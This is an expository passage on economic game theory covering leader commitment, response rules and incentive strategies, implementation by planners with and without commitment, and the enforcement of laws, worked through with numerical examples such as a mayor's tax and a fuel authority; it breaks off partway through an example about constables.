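In the duopoly, the leader earns almost twice as much with a response rule as she does by committing to an output. She can produce enough to drive the price to zero, so L₂ = 0 and the follower will accept any positive profit. She announces that she will produce a/2 if he keeps to some tiny output and will flood the market if he produces any other amount. He produces the tiny output, and she earns almost a²/4, the profit of a monopolist.

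In the mayor's game, Γ₂ guarantees her only 3 if she can't randomize, because Down-Right is then the best outcome for her that gives the owner more than L₂, which is 0. With mixed responses she can guarantee nearly 4, as in the table above. G₁ and G₃ are both 3.5 when she may mix, lower than G₂ because her threat is weaker. In Γ₂ the owner has already moved when she responds, so she can always choose the tax that leaves him with nothing. In Γ₃ he can submit the rule "build if the probability of the high tax is below 1/2, and otherwise keep the old plant", which gives him at least 1/2 whatever probabilities she then chooses.

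Small payments can replace the lottery. If the leader can promise the follower money as well as a move, and has enough of it, G₂ becomes the largest value, over all pairs of moves, of

min[f₁, f₁ + f₂ − L₂].

The leader picks the pair she wants and, if it gives the follower less than L₂, pays him the difference. For example, the mayor could announce that she will set the low tax if the owner keeps his plant, and the high tax plus a token payment if he builds. He builds to get the token payment, and she keeps nearly 4.

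Germeier's school used the three games as models of how a central authority can run an economy. In Γ₁, the authority announces prices and the producers respond to them. In Γ₂, it announces rewards and penalties for what they produce. In Γ₃, it distributes resources according to how each producer would use them.

Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, proves a version of the theorem in which followers break ties in the leader's favor, and gives an example in which the two kinds of commitment give the leader very different payoffs. Each player picks a number from −1 to 1. The leader's payoff is her number minus the follower's, and the follower's payoff is the sum of the two. If she can commit only to a number, he picks 1 whatever she does, so she does best by also picking 1, which gives her 0. If she instead announces that she will pick 1 if he picks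 −1, and −1 otherwise, he can do no better than pick −1, and she gets 2.

The result extends to many followers who see the rule and then play an equilibrium among themselves. The leader can sustain any combination of moves that gives each follower at least as much as he could secure by deviating alone and being punished. To do this, she must observe every follower's move and be able to respond to the whole combination.

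Punishing a follower often hurts the leader too. A firm that floods the market, for example, earns nothing while it does so. If a follower deviated anyway, by mistake or to test the leader, she would prefer not to carry out the threat, so all these results require that she be bound to it. In long relationships, a reputation for carrying out threats can sometimes replace a binding commitment.

### Incentive strategies in control engineering

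Control engineers outside the Soviet Union arrived at response rules around 1980. A controller measures what a system does and adjusts an input in response. Yu-Chi Ho, Peter Luh, Ramal Muralidharan and Geert Jan Olsder applied this idea to systems of people with their own aims, and asked when a leader can steer them to the result she wants. They called such a rule an *incentive strategy*. Later authors call it a reverse or inverse Stackelberg strategy.

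In *Stochastic Multicriteria Decision Problems with Multilevels of Hierarchy*, Basar (1981) studied a chain of command with three decision-makers, each trying to minimise their own cost function. The first announces a response rule, the second then announces one to the third, and the third acts. Basar gives conditions under which the first can choose a rule that makes the other two jointly minimise the first's cost. This can work even if the first's decision doesn't directly affect the third's cost, because the rule gives the second a reason to steer the third. The result extends to longer chains, with each level forcing the next.

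Under Basar's rules, the leader first works out what everyone would do if they all shared her goal. She then announces that she will play her part of that plan, plus a correction proportional to how far the others depart from their parts. These rules are called affine because her action is a straight-line function of theirs. Affine rules have a practical advantage over Germeier's punishments because a follower who misses the target slightly is punished only slightly.

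Worku, Tsegaw and Kassa (2022), in *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games*, give conditions under which an affine rule is enough to make the leader's target the best choice for the next player down. That player likes some combinations of moves at least as well as the target. The leader's rule confines him to a line, or to a plane if there are more moves to consider. If the line or plane touches the set of those combinations only at the target, the target is his best choice. One requirement is that a small change in the leader's move matters to him at the target. Otherwise a correction to her move would give him no reason to stay there.

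A tax on electricity is a simple case. Suppose a household would like to use 3 units of power at peak times, and using x units causes it an inconvenience of (x − 3)². A planner wants it to use 2. At x = 2, inconvenience falls at a rate of 2 per unit as use rises, so she sets a tax of 2 per unit, with an allowance of 2 units. The household pays 2(x − 2), or receives money if it uses less than its allowance. The sum of its inconvenience and tax, (x − 3)² + 2(x − 2), is lowest at x = 2, where it pays no tax.

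Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, prove that this kind of affine rule charges the least of its class for every possible action. The class consists of all smooth rules that achieve the planner's target and in which each person's payment depends only on their own action and never grows more slowly as the action increases.

### Followers who break ties the wrong way

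Many leader-follower models assume that a follower who is indifferent between several actions chooses the one the leader prefers. Soviet and Russian researchers called this the benevolence hypothesis, and Novikov notes that small bonuses can make it unnecessary in incentive problems. When the leader commits to a mixed strategy, the standard defence of the assumption is von Stengel and Zamir's result that, in most games, she can get as close as she likes to the payoff she would receive if ties went her way, even when they go against her.

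Bulinski and colleagues accept that result but show that the commitment can be fragile. They call a best commitment *unstable* if the follower has another best response that leaves the leader worse off. If both players' payoffs are drawn at random from continuous distributions, there is with probability one a single best commitment, which is stable if it is a pure move and unstable if it is a mixed strategy.

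The reason is partly geometric. As long as the follower's best response stays the same, the leader's expected payoff changes at a constant rate as she shifts her probabilities, so she keeps shifting them until she reaches either a pure move or a point where the follower is about to switch to another response. If her optimum is mixed, it must be one of these switching points. The response he is about to switch to can't be better for her, or she would have planned for it, and it would be equally good only by coincidence.

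The mayor's even mix is unstable. If the owner keeps his plant, which costs him nothing, her payoff falls from 3.5 to 1.5. She can protect herself by setting the high tax less often:

| Probability of the high tax | Her payoff if he builds | What he loses by not building | Her payoff if he does not build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.49 | 3.49 | 0.02 | 1.49 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
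| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

In theory he builds at 0.49, but an owner who is careless or bears a small grudge may not. If she gives up another 0.09, his loss from that mistake is ten times as large. How far she should go depends on how reliably he pursues his own interest, which can't be inferred from the payoffs alone. Bulinski and colleagues also prove that when the leader's payoffs are drawn from a wide range, an unstable optimum with only a small amount at stake is unlikely. A leader whose best plan is mixed should therefore expect a serious loss if the follower responds wrongly.

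### Followers who do not see the move clearly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, raised a more basic problem. Leader-follower models assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell found that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the leader's move eliminates the first-mover advantage.

Suppose the mayor sets the tax and the owner then receives a report of it that is wrong 1% of the time. There is no equilibrium in which she always sets the low tax and he builds. If he were certain that she had set it low, he would treat any report of a high tax as an error and build anyway, so she could set it high without deterring him, and would. The only equilibrium without mixed strategies is the one from simultaneous play, in which she sets the high tax and he ignores the report and keeps his plant. The same argument holds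 if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this result depends largely on the restriction to pure strategies. Bagwell's game also has a mixed-strategy equilibrium that is close to Stackelberg's result when the noise is small. In the mayor's case, let ε be the probability of a wrong report, and suppose she sets the low tax with probability 1 − ε. A report of a high tax is then equally likely to be true or false, so the owner is indifferent and may choose at random. He always builds after a report of a low tax, and builds with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε) after a report of a high one, which makes the mayor indifferent between the two taxes. Her expected payoff is about 2.99 if 1% of reports are wrong and 2.875 if 10% are, compared with 3 under perfect observation.

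In a third equilibrium, also mixed, she gets only a little more than 2. Equilibrium analysis alone therefore doesn't determine whether she keeps the advantage. Van Damme and Hurkens developed a theory of how players select among equilibria, under which they select the one near Stackelberg's result.

Huck and Müller tested the question at Humboldt University in Berlin in 1998. The leader's payoffs were 1.60, 3.20, 4.80 and 6.40 marks, which are the mayor's 1, 2, 3 and 4 multiplied by 1.6, and the follower had the same incentives as the factory owner. The main sessions involved 120 economics students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each of three levels of noise. They played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote down a move, hid it in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the signal written on the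 outside of the envelope was true. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders made the Stackelberg move, the equivalent of the low tax.

| Wrong signals | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts numbers near zero in the lower two rows. The first-round result at 10% noise is somewhat consistent with this prediction, but the leaders' choices moved away from it as they gained experience. Oddly, leaders eventually made the Stackelberg move more often with 1% noise than with none. Huck and Müller attribute this to boredom, because students in the version without noise understood it after two rounds and some then seemed to switch for variety.

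The followers' behaviour suggests why commitment kept its value. In the last round at 10% noise, 12 of the 13 followers who received the Stackelberg signal gave the response that suited their signal, as did all seven who received the other one. They mostly took the signal at face value instead of working out what the leader must have done. Against an owner who does this, the mayor expects 2.8 from the low tax and 2.2 from the high one, so she should commit. The groups were small and the students already knew some game theory, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction of change. The published version of *Perfect versus imperfect observability* also reports no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

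Followers may also be able to choose how closely they observe the leader. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) studies contests in which second players can give up some of their payoff for a more precise signal of the first player's action. These contests have a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

### Leaders who do not know the followers' payoffs

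Each of the leader's calculations so far has used the follower's payoffs. Suppose the mayor sets the high tax with probability 0.49, believing that the owner gains 1 by building under a low tax, but he actually gains 0.8. The owner builds only if that probability is below 0.44, so he keeps his plant, and the mayor gets 1.49 instead of the 3.49 she expected.

The leader could plan for the worst case. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes a leader who knows only a list of payoff functions that the follower might have. She can ask him which one is his and make her response rule depend on his answer. If he too cares only about what he can guarantee himself, she can secure the lowest value of G₂ across the functions on the list. If the game repeats indefinitely, she can learn from his responses and eventually get almost as much as if she had known his payoffs from the start.

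In the electricity tax example, the planner can learn quickly. Suppose she knows only that the household's costs are quadratic. The household uses 3 units without a tax and 2.5 with a tax of 1. She can infer that each further 1 of tax reduces consumption by half a unit, so a tax of 2 will bring it down to her target of 2. Ratliff, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation*, propose a procedure of this type for an electricity company. Each round, the company sets an incentive, observes how much power the household uses and updates its estimate of what the household wants. If the household's satisfaction is a polynomial function of its consumption, the company can identify that function exactly from a limited number of informative rounds.

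Vasileiou and colleagues allow for errors in the planner's observations and for people's choices affecting one another. Their planner alternates between incentives chosen to reveal people's costs and those that are best according to her current estimates. They prove that after t rounds, her estimation error is at most of order 1/√t. Her total loss compared with a planner who knew everything from the start, measured in squared terms, is at most of order √t · log t, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume that people's marginal costs are polynomials of a known degree and that each incentive leads to a single equilibrium. They checked the predicted rates in simulations, not with actual consumers.

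Ratliff and colleagues also assume that the household is *myopic*, meaning that it responds to the present incentive without considering how its response will affect later ones. A household that looked ahead could mislead the planner. Facing the tax of 1, with the allowance of 2 units, it could use 2.2 units instead of 2.5, which would raise its total cost in that round from 0.75 to 0.84. The planner would then overestimate how strongly the household responds to the tax, and would set the next tax at 1.25 instead of 2. The household's cost in the next round would be about 0.86 instead of 1, so its combined cost over the two rounds would be lower even if the planner discovered the deception immediately afterwards.

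## The rule-maker as a player who answers in her own interest

Germeier's leader gets what she wants by threatening responses that would hurt her too, so she has to be bound to carry them out. In 1974 the economist Gary Becker described a ruler who needs no threats. Suppose a father always divides everything his two children have equally between them. They have 100 in total, and the boy can gain 10 by doing something that makes his sister lose 30. If he does it, the total falls to 80 and his share drops from 50 to 40, so he won't do it even if he is entirely selfish. Becker called this the rotten-kid theorem. Amartya Sen had argued in 1966 that an egalitarian head of a household doesn't need to commit to a scheme of rewards, because each member already has reason to give the others' interests the same weight as their own.

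The argument depends on what the father knows. Suppose the boy can earn 10 by doing work that he dislikes as much as losing 6. If his father can see only income, the boy gets back only 5, so he doesn't work. If his father can also see the effort and compensates him for it, the boy works and each child ends up 2 better off. Baliga and colleagues apply Becker's idea to a planner who lacks information that everyone else has.

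### A planner who listens and then decides

In this model, the outcome the planner wants depends on the *state*, meaning everything relevant that she doesn't know, such as people's preferences. At least three other players, called agents, all know the state. Each sends her a message at the same time. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff or commit anyone to anything. She then revises her beliefs and picks an outcome.

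Let p(θ) be the probability that she first gives to state θ, and let U(a, θ) be her payoff from outcome a in that state. If the messages tell her only that the state lies in a set T, she picks the outcome that maximises

Σ p(θ) U(a, θ), summed over the states θ in T.

The planner chooses the outcome herself, so there is no outcome function. She wants her favourite outcome in every state. Baliga and colleagues call it *interactive implementation* when every equilibrium achieves this.

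An equilibrium must meet three conditions. No agent gains by changing his message, given how the planner will respond. The planner's response to each message the agents send is best for her, given a correct understanding of when they send it. Her response to any message they never send is best for her under some belief about the state.

The last condition removes empty threats. In Maskin's fuel example, the authority relied on the threat of supplying nuclear power, which it wanted in neither state. An authority that decides after listening will never supply nuclear power if no belief could make it want to. Maskin and Sjöström (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, describe the same problem for a planner who has published a mechanism. When an agent sends a message that should not occur in equilibrium, the mechanism may prescribe an outcome that the planner dislikes regardless of what she now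 believes, and she may prefer to "tear up" her own rules.

The game without commitment always has an honest equilibrium, but its other equilibria cause problems. In the honest equilibrium, all the agents report the true state and the planner follows the majority if one of them dissents, so a single agent can't change the outcome by lying.

### Babbling and reliable objections

Suppose the agents all send the same message in every state. The planner learns nothing and picks a *compromise*, the outcome that is best for her given her initial beliefs. If she treats any other message as uninformative too, no agent can affect the outcome, so none has a reason to send a different message. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

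There is always an equilibrium in which the planner learns nothing from the agents' messages, and full implementation requires every equilibrium to achieve her goal. Baliga and colleagues conclude that without some further restriction on the planner's beliefs, she can implement her goal only if a single outcome is best for her in every state, in which case she could choose it without asking the agents.

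The added restriction comes from the economist Joseph Farrell. When an agent says something unexpected, the planner should ask in which states the agent would gain by saying it. The fuel example shows how this works.

The authority wants oil in state 1 and gas in state 2. Suppose a third consumer, Carol, joins Alice and Bob. She knows the state but doesn't mind which fuel she gets. Suppose also that the right fuel is worth 10 to the authority, coal is worth 7 in either state, and anything else is worth 0. State 1 has probability 0.6. If the authority learns nothing about the state, it expects 6 from oil, 4 from gas and 7 from coal, so it supplies coal.

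Suppose that everyone is babbling and the state is 1. Alice then says that the state is 1 and that the authority should use oil. She prefers oil to coal in state 1, but oil is her last choice in state 2, so she would not ask for it there. The authority can therefore believe her, and once it does, it wants to use oil. Her message thus breaks the babbling equilibrium.

Alice's objection is *reliable*. In general, let S be the set of states that the other agents' messages leave open, and suppose an objector claims that the state lies in a smaller part of S, called T. His objection is reliable if it meets two conditions. In every state in T, he strictly prefers what the planner would choose if she believed him to the equilibrium outcome. In every state of S outside T, he likes the equilibrium outcome at least as well. Baliga and colleagues keep only the equilibria to which nobody has a reliable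 objection, and these always include the honest equilibria.

An objection needs a message that the agents don't otherwise send. If they babbled by picking at random from every available message, no message would stand out, so Baliga and colleagues assume that they don't. They also assume that the planner understands the agents' language, since a message that doesn't itself affect payoffs couldn't convey anything otherwise.

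### Where each planner succeeds

In one of their examples, two people trade two goods, and a third person who wants neither good is included to bring the number to three. The planner wants the allocation that a competitive market would produce, which differs between two states. If she learns nothing, she picks a compromise between the two allocations. The first trader prefers the market allocation for state 1 to this compromise in both states, so she has no reason to believe him when he says that the state is 1. The second trader does not want to persuade her of it. The same problem arises in state 2, so babbling remains an equilibrium, and in it the planner does not get the allocation she wants.

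A planner bound by a mechanism can implement this goal. Suppose the state is 1 but everyone says it is 2. Her mechanism lets the first trader ask for a different allocation, which he prefers to the market allocation for state 2 only if the state is really 1. She has promised to deliver this allocation, so she must do so even if she would not want it in any state. A planner without commitment would refuse, so the trader would gain nothing by asking.

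The fuel authority is in the same position if coal is worth 5 to it instead of 7. Under babbling, it then supplies oil, from which it expects 6. It would rather supply gas in state 2, but Alice prefers gas to oil in both states and Bob prefers oil to gas in both, so neither can make a believable case for gas. Maskin's game form still works, as long as the authority is bound to supply nuclear power if the consumers' moves call for it.

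Another of their trading examples reverses the result. Any allocation that a trader in state 2 prefers to the state 1 market allocation is one he also prefers to it in state 1, which violates Maskin's monotonicity condition. If the traders always report state 1, a bound planner cannot reward a trader for objecting when the report is false without also rewarding him for objecting when it is true, so she ends up with the state 1 allocation in both states.

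A planner without commitment understands that the agents say "state 1" whatever the true state is, so she ignores their message and picks her compromise allocation. The first trader prefers the state 2 allocation to this compromise only in state 2, so she believes him when he asks for that allocation. This rules out the babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, and she gets what she wants in every equilibrium that remains.

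Maskin's variation on the fuel example works the same way. No game form can implement the authority's goal, which is oil in state 1 and nuclear in state 2. But if coal is again worth 7 to an authority without commitment, babbling leads it to supply coal. Alice prefers nuclear to coal only in state 2, so she has a reliable objection in that state.

Neither planner is always stronger. A bound planner can promise outcomes she would never choose, while a planner without commitment can respond differently to the same words, depending on how the agents are using them. Baliga and Sjöström call knowledge of that use *equilibrium knowledge*. A designer can't write it into her rule in advance, because there is no equilibrium to know about until the game exists. Baliga and Sjöström defend the assumption that a planner without commitment can recognise empty talk on the grounds that equilibrium analysis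 assumes as much of every other player, and they know of no good argument for exempting her.

### Reliable monotonicity

With two states, the condition for success is short. Let a₁ and a₂ be the outcomes that the planner wants in states 1 and 2, and let c be her compromise. Some agent must either

- prefer a₁ to c in state 1 but not in state 2, or
- prefer a₂ to c in state 2 but not in state 1.

Maskin's condition also requires a change in somebody's ranking, but it is easier to meet in that the change can be relative to any other outcome, not only the compromise. But it requires a change for each of the two outcomes, while a single reliable objection in either state is enough to prevent babbling.

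The only part of the planner's preferences that matters for Maskin's condition is her favourite outcome in each state. Reliable monotonicity also depends on her second choices, because they determine the compromise. Cutting the value of coal from 7 to 5 left the authority's favourite fuels unchanged but turned success into failure.

With more states, the agents can reveal part of what they know and hide the rest, so the general condition covers every pattern of concealment that they could keep up in equilibrium. If the planner's compromise falls short in any of the states that she can't tell apart, some agent must have a reliable objection in some state. Baliga and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and they give two versions of it. In the stricter one, *weak reliable monotonicity*, an objection has to work for every belief that the planner might hold about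 the relative likelihood of the states that she can't tell apart. In the other, it has to work only when she keeps her original relative probabilities. The two versions are the same when there are only two states.

Whether an objection works can also depend on who has revealed what. In an example with three states, the planner learns whether the state is the third one but can't tell the first from the second. If all the agents reveal this much, one of them can credibly add that the state is the second. If he alone reveals it, the added claim isn't credible, because he would also like to make it in the third state and the others' messages don't rule that state out.

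Without commitment, a planner can't implement some goals that satisfy Maskin's condition, however she ranks the outcomes below her first choice. Baliga and colleagues construct an example in a trading economy with four states.

### A keeper who learns nothing

Corchon, Chakravorti and Wilkie (1993), in *Credible Implementation*, also object to mechanisms with punishments that the designer would not want to carry out. In their model, as Baliga and colleagues describe it, a benevolent but mindless keeper runs the mechanism. She doesn't draw conclusions from the agents' messages or try to work out their strategies, so she never learns the state. But she will deliver only outcomes that the goal prescribes in at least one state.

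This is a severe limit. In the original fuel example, the keeper may supply only oil or gas. Alice prefers gas in both states and Bob prefers oil in both, so no game form confined to these two fuels can separate the states. In economies where people trade, Corchon and colleagues show that the keeper can implement the rule that accepts every efficient outcome except the dictatorial ones. She can't implement any fair rule, or any efficient rule that leaves everyone at least as well off as they started.

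They also reach the paradoxical conclusion that a designer can have too much information about the economy. The fuel example suggests a reason. If the authority thought coal or nuclear power might be the right choice in some states, the keeper could use those fuels as threats, though she would also have to get the right result in those states. An authority that has ruled out those states has fewer outcomes to work with. The planner in Baliga and colleagues' model can use an outcome only if it is best for her under some belief, but unlike the keeper, she can learn from what she hears.

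### A small amount of discretion

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) places the rule-maker between full commitment and no commitment. A principal announces how she will respond to a single agent's message. The announcement binds her with probability χ, and otherwise she takes the action that is best for her given the message. The agent's payoff depends only on her action, so he ranks her actions the same way in every state.

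In one example, an audit company gives a bank a score between 0 and 1. The company's payoff is the score if the bank has high standards, and 1 minus the score if it has low ones. The bank's payoff is the square root of its score. The probability that the bank has high standards is 0.4. Without further information, the company gives a score of 0 and has an expected payoff of 0.6.

Under Iakovlev's formula for the best plan with full commitment, a bank that reports high standards gets a score of 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, while a bank that reports low standards gets 1/9 for certain. Either report is worth 1/3 to the bank, so it has no reason either to lie or to be honest. If the bank is honest, the company expects about 0.67. If the bank picks its report without regard to its standards, the company expects between 0.53 and 0.58, which is less than it would expect without asking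 for a report.

A little discretion makes this plan fail. The plan leaves the bank indifferent, so its choice of report depends only on the small chance that the company will be free to respond as it likes. If the company trusted the reports, it would use that freedom to give a score of 1 for "high" and 0 for "low", so every bank would claim high standards. Iakovlev proves more generally that if the principal keeps the same plan while the chance of discretion shrinks towards zero, even her best equilibrium payoff ends up no higher than she could get from cheap talk, which here is 0.6.

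The principal can do better by redesigning the plan to take her discretion into account. Suppose there are two types of agent, high and low, and the agent's payoff equals her action, from 0 to 1. When she is free, she acts higher the more likely she thinks the high type is, and chooses 0 or 1 only if she is certain. Her plan is to answer "low" with 0 and "high" with 1, and it binds her half the time. If the agent uses both messages, they must be worth the same to him. Let a(low) and a(high) be her free responses. Then

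½ · 0 + ½ · a(low) = ½ · 1 + ½ · a(high),

so a(low) − a(high) = 1. She must answer "low" with 1 and "high" with 0 when she is free, which she will do only if the high type always says "low" and the low type always says "high". Iakovlev calls this the Socrates Effect. The agent lies so consistently that she learns the truth.

When the plan binds her, she acts on the lie and does exactly the wrong thing. She can reduce this loss by binding herself more often. If the plan binds her with probability χ, her two committed answers need to differ only by (1 − χ)/χ, which is 1/9 at 90% and about 1/100 at 99%. With two states and preferences like these, Iakovlev proves that she can guarantee herself a payoff as close as she likes to the best one under full commitment. With more states she usually can't, because the most she can count on is an answer to a yes-or-no question. In an insurance example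 with three risk types, the insurer gets 0.21 without communication, can guarantee about 0.23, and would get 0.27 from the best plan under full commitment if every applicant were honest.

These guarantees leave out equilibria in which every type sends the same message. No mechanism in Iakovlev's model can eliminate them, and Iakovlev sets them aside partly because experiments suggest that people avoid such strategies. This is a large exception, since Baliga and colleagues set out to remove exactly this kind of pure babbling. Iakovlev is mainly concerned with lenders and insurers that let an algorithm decide most cases and a person decide the rest. By this standard, full automation is never best.

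### A planner bound only by a constitution

Baliga and colleagues suggest two other ways to bind a planner in part. One is for her to commit not to change an outcome unless she gains at least some small amount. *Time-consistent implementation* (2024) develops a related idea for governments that lose something if they depart from an announced response, and finds that an arbitrarily small ability to commit is enough in many games with continuous actions.

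Alternatively, the planner might adopt a "constitution" that forbids certain outcomes and leaves her free to choose among the rest. This can be practical when a court can't check what the agents told her, because the court only needs to see which outcome she chose.

A constitution in which the fuel authority forbids itself to supply gas would help it in the case where it failed, with coal worth 5. If the consumers babble, the authority still supplies oil. In state 2, however, the best fuel it can now offer is coal, which Alice prefers to oil in that state but not in state 1. She therefore has a reliable objection, and only equilibria that reveal the state survive. The authority supplies oil in state 1 and coal in state 2, and expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. Without the constitution, it would get 10 if the consumers were honest but only 6 if they babbled. The ban works because Alice wanted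 gas in both states, so while gas was available, nobody could believe her when she said the state was 2.

*Optimal limited authority for principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies a constitution of this kind with one informed agent. Suppose the right budget for a university department is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the head of department knows the right budget, and he always wants 0.2 more than that. The university's loss is the square of the difference between the budget it sets and the right one. If it learns nothing, it sets 0.5 and loses 0.083 on average. The table gives the best equilibrium for the university under each arrangement.

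| What the university can commit to | Resulting budget | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 or 0.55 | 0.061 |
| Letting the head decide | Whatever he wants | 0.040 |
| A list of two permitted budgets | 0.29 or 0.71 | 0.039 |
| Any rule it likes | Whatever he wants, up to 0.8 | 0.029 |

Without commitment, the head admits that the right budget is low only if it is below 0.1. With the list, he admits this up to 0.3, because he now loses less by reporting low. The university would like to set 0.15 after a low report and 0.65 after a high one. Neither is on the list, so it chooses the nearest permitted budget, which in each case is the one the head recommended. It therefore follows his advice without having promised to. Kolotilin and colleagues show that in settings like this one, every decision on the best list is higher than the university would want after hearing the report. However,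 they consider only the best equilibrium, and babbling remains possible under the list.

Kolotilin and colleagues also find that a principal may do better with fewer options than she could credibly keep. In this example, a list of three budgets can also work, but the best such list has an average loss of 0.043. When permitted budgets are close together, the university is tempted to answer a high request with the next budget down, and the list has to be distorted to prevent this. They offer their model as an explanation for academic tenure. After a probationary period, a university must either promote a lecturer or let them go, even though it could imagine many offers in between, and it never promises to accept the department's recommendation.

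## The view that enforcers are players too

A constitution can limit a planner to a list of permitted outcomes only if a court strikes down the others, and judges make their own choices. Other commitments also depend on people. A seller leaves an object unsold because somebody would stop her from selling it below the reserve price, and a mayor keeps to a promised tax because somebody would punish her for breaking the promise. On the fourth view of the rule-maker, a complete model includes all these people as players, with their own moves and payoffs, and leaves nobody outside the game to enforce the rules on them.

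### Illegal moves

Hurwicz divides the moves a player can make into legal ones and illegal ones, which the rules forbid but the player can make anyway. The *desired game* contains only the legal moves. The *true game* contains both kinds, and its outcome function gives the actual consequences of breaking the rules.

Suppose again that a national law forbids the mayor from setting the high tax. In the desired game she can only set the low one, so the owner builds the larger plant and she gets 3. In the true game she can still bill him at the high rate, which gives her 4 once he has built. If nobody would stop her, the owner expects the high tax and keeps his old plant, as he did before the law. The law works only if setting an illegal tax would reduce her payoff by more than 1, for example because a court would fine her.

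Hurwicz rejects the argument, made by some economists, that Nash equilibria are self-enforcing because no player gains by deviating alone. These economists compare a player's equilibrium strategy only with other legal strategies, and they take for granted the machinery that delivers the promised outcomes. The low tax with the larger plant is an equilibrium of the desired game, but in the true game the mayor gains 1 by deviating if she can get away with it.

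Successful enforcement could mean that every illegal strategy is worse for a player than some legal one, whatever the others do. Hurwicz considers this too strict and prefers a weaker standard, because a normally law-abiding person may lose by obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it. He also separates enforcement from *implementation*, which includes everything needed to make a rule work. A pension law, for example, needs money, agencies and a way to check who qualifies, even if nobody tries to cheat. Implementation succeeds when the equilibrium outcomes of the true game match those of the desired game.

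### The regress of guardians

The title of Hurwicz's lecture comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who warned husbands against setting guards over their wives because the guards could not be trusted either. If a judge has to fine the mayor, a second official may have to stop the judge from taking a bribe from her, and a third may have to watch the second. This chain could continue forever, but Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Even if each guardian can watch several others, they may not have enough capacity to watch everyone.

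He nevertheless observes that people mostly obey many rules, and he offers several explanations. Some devices enforce a rule without a guardian, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are what he calls *intervenors*, people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have the power, money or standing to discourage it in others. In the model, an intervenor is a player whose payoffs make illegal moves unattractive and whose strategies include ways of influencing other people.

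The regress can also stop even if everyone is selfish. Voters can remove an official who tolerates corrupt subordinates, which gives the next official a reason to behave. The voters are third-level guardians, and the first-level police guard them in turn. Hurwicz also imagines three guards in a circle, each watching the next, with one also watching the treasure. In one real case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up through their supervisors. Unelected higher judicial officials set up a sting that led to arrests, advanced the officials' own careers and protected them from blame.

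None of this guarantees success. Hurwicz gives Prohibition as a possible example of a rule that a society could not implement, given what its members wanted. His circle of guards also works only if watching ensures honesty, since three guards who all expect one another to look away could share the treasure.

### Laws that change no payoffs

Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016), in *Laws and Authority*, take the argument further by starting from a single "Game of Life" that includes every person, present and future. A player's strategies cover everything he could physically do in any circumstances, including arresting people, obeying orders and ignoring them. The outcome function is the laws of physics, so if enough strong people try to lock somebody up, they succeed, whether or not a statute requires it.

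Passing a law does not add or remove strategies in this game, or change the physical result of any combination of actions. If people care only about physical results, it does not change their payoffs either. If the law also conveys no new information, the game has the same Nash equilibria before and after it passes. The law is then cheap talk, and it can affect conduct only by changing which equilibrium people expect.

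For example, suppose a law sets an income tax of 12.27% and everyone pays. Without the law, the same conduct would still be an equilibrium if tax officials, judges and jailers all behaved as if the law existed. A judge who refused to convict would face dismissal by people who were also behaving as if it existed. Mailath and colleagues give real examples. Mexican law remained in use in California long after the United States had taken the territory. During the Second World War, American officials and courts went along with the imprisonment of Japanese Americans, despite a constitutional guarantee of due process. A law can also exist without being followed, as when Connecticut banned contraceptives for years while shops sold them openly.

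The argument depends on the assumption that a law does not itself change payoffs. Mailath and colleagues accept that a law can change the game by making people feel guilty about an act that did not trouble them before, but they set this effect aside to study a law's other effects.

Basu's *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018) gives a compact three-player version. Two citizens each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and an enforcer chooses whether to fine defectors. The numbers are the payoffs of the first citizen, the second citizen and the enforcer, in that order.

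| Citizens' choices | Enforcer does not fine | Enforcer fines |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7, 7, 0 | 7, 7, 1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 1, 8, 2 | 1, 6, 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 8, 1, 2 | 6, 1, 1 |
| Both defect | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 1 |

In the usual account, a law against defecting imposes a fine that lowers a defector's payoff by 2, which makes cooperation an equilibrium. In Basu's game, the enforcer can impose that fine without any law. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria: one in which both citizens defect and the enforcer does nothing, and one in which both cooperate and the enforcer would fine anyone who defected. A law can move the players from the first to the second by changing what each expects the other two to do.

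Odorović (2020), reviewing Basu's book, asks why a police officer would enforce anything. If the officer fears punishment from a superior, the model should include that punishment, and Odorović doubts that it could exist without a law. On this account, only the law can change the officer's incentives. Basu's table does not explain the enforcer's payoffs. But a superior who punishes idle officers is another player and could punish them without a statute, so adding the superior to the model would not refute the general claim.

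### One law, obeyed or ignored

A model can include enforcers' reasons for acting if each enforcer's reasons depend on what the others do. Suppose a law forbids a factory owner to dump waste in a river and sets a fine of 4. Dumping saves him 3. Two constables see whether he has dumped, and each then decides whether to go to the factory, which takes effort worth 1 to the constable. The owner can turn away one constable but not two. If both go, they collect the fine and split it equally. The table shows the constables' payoffs if the owner has dumped.

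| | Second goes | Second stays away |
|---|---|---|
| First goes | 1, 1 | −1, 0 |
| First stays away | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

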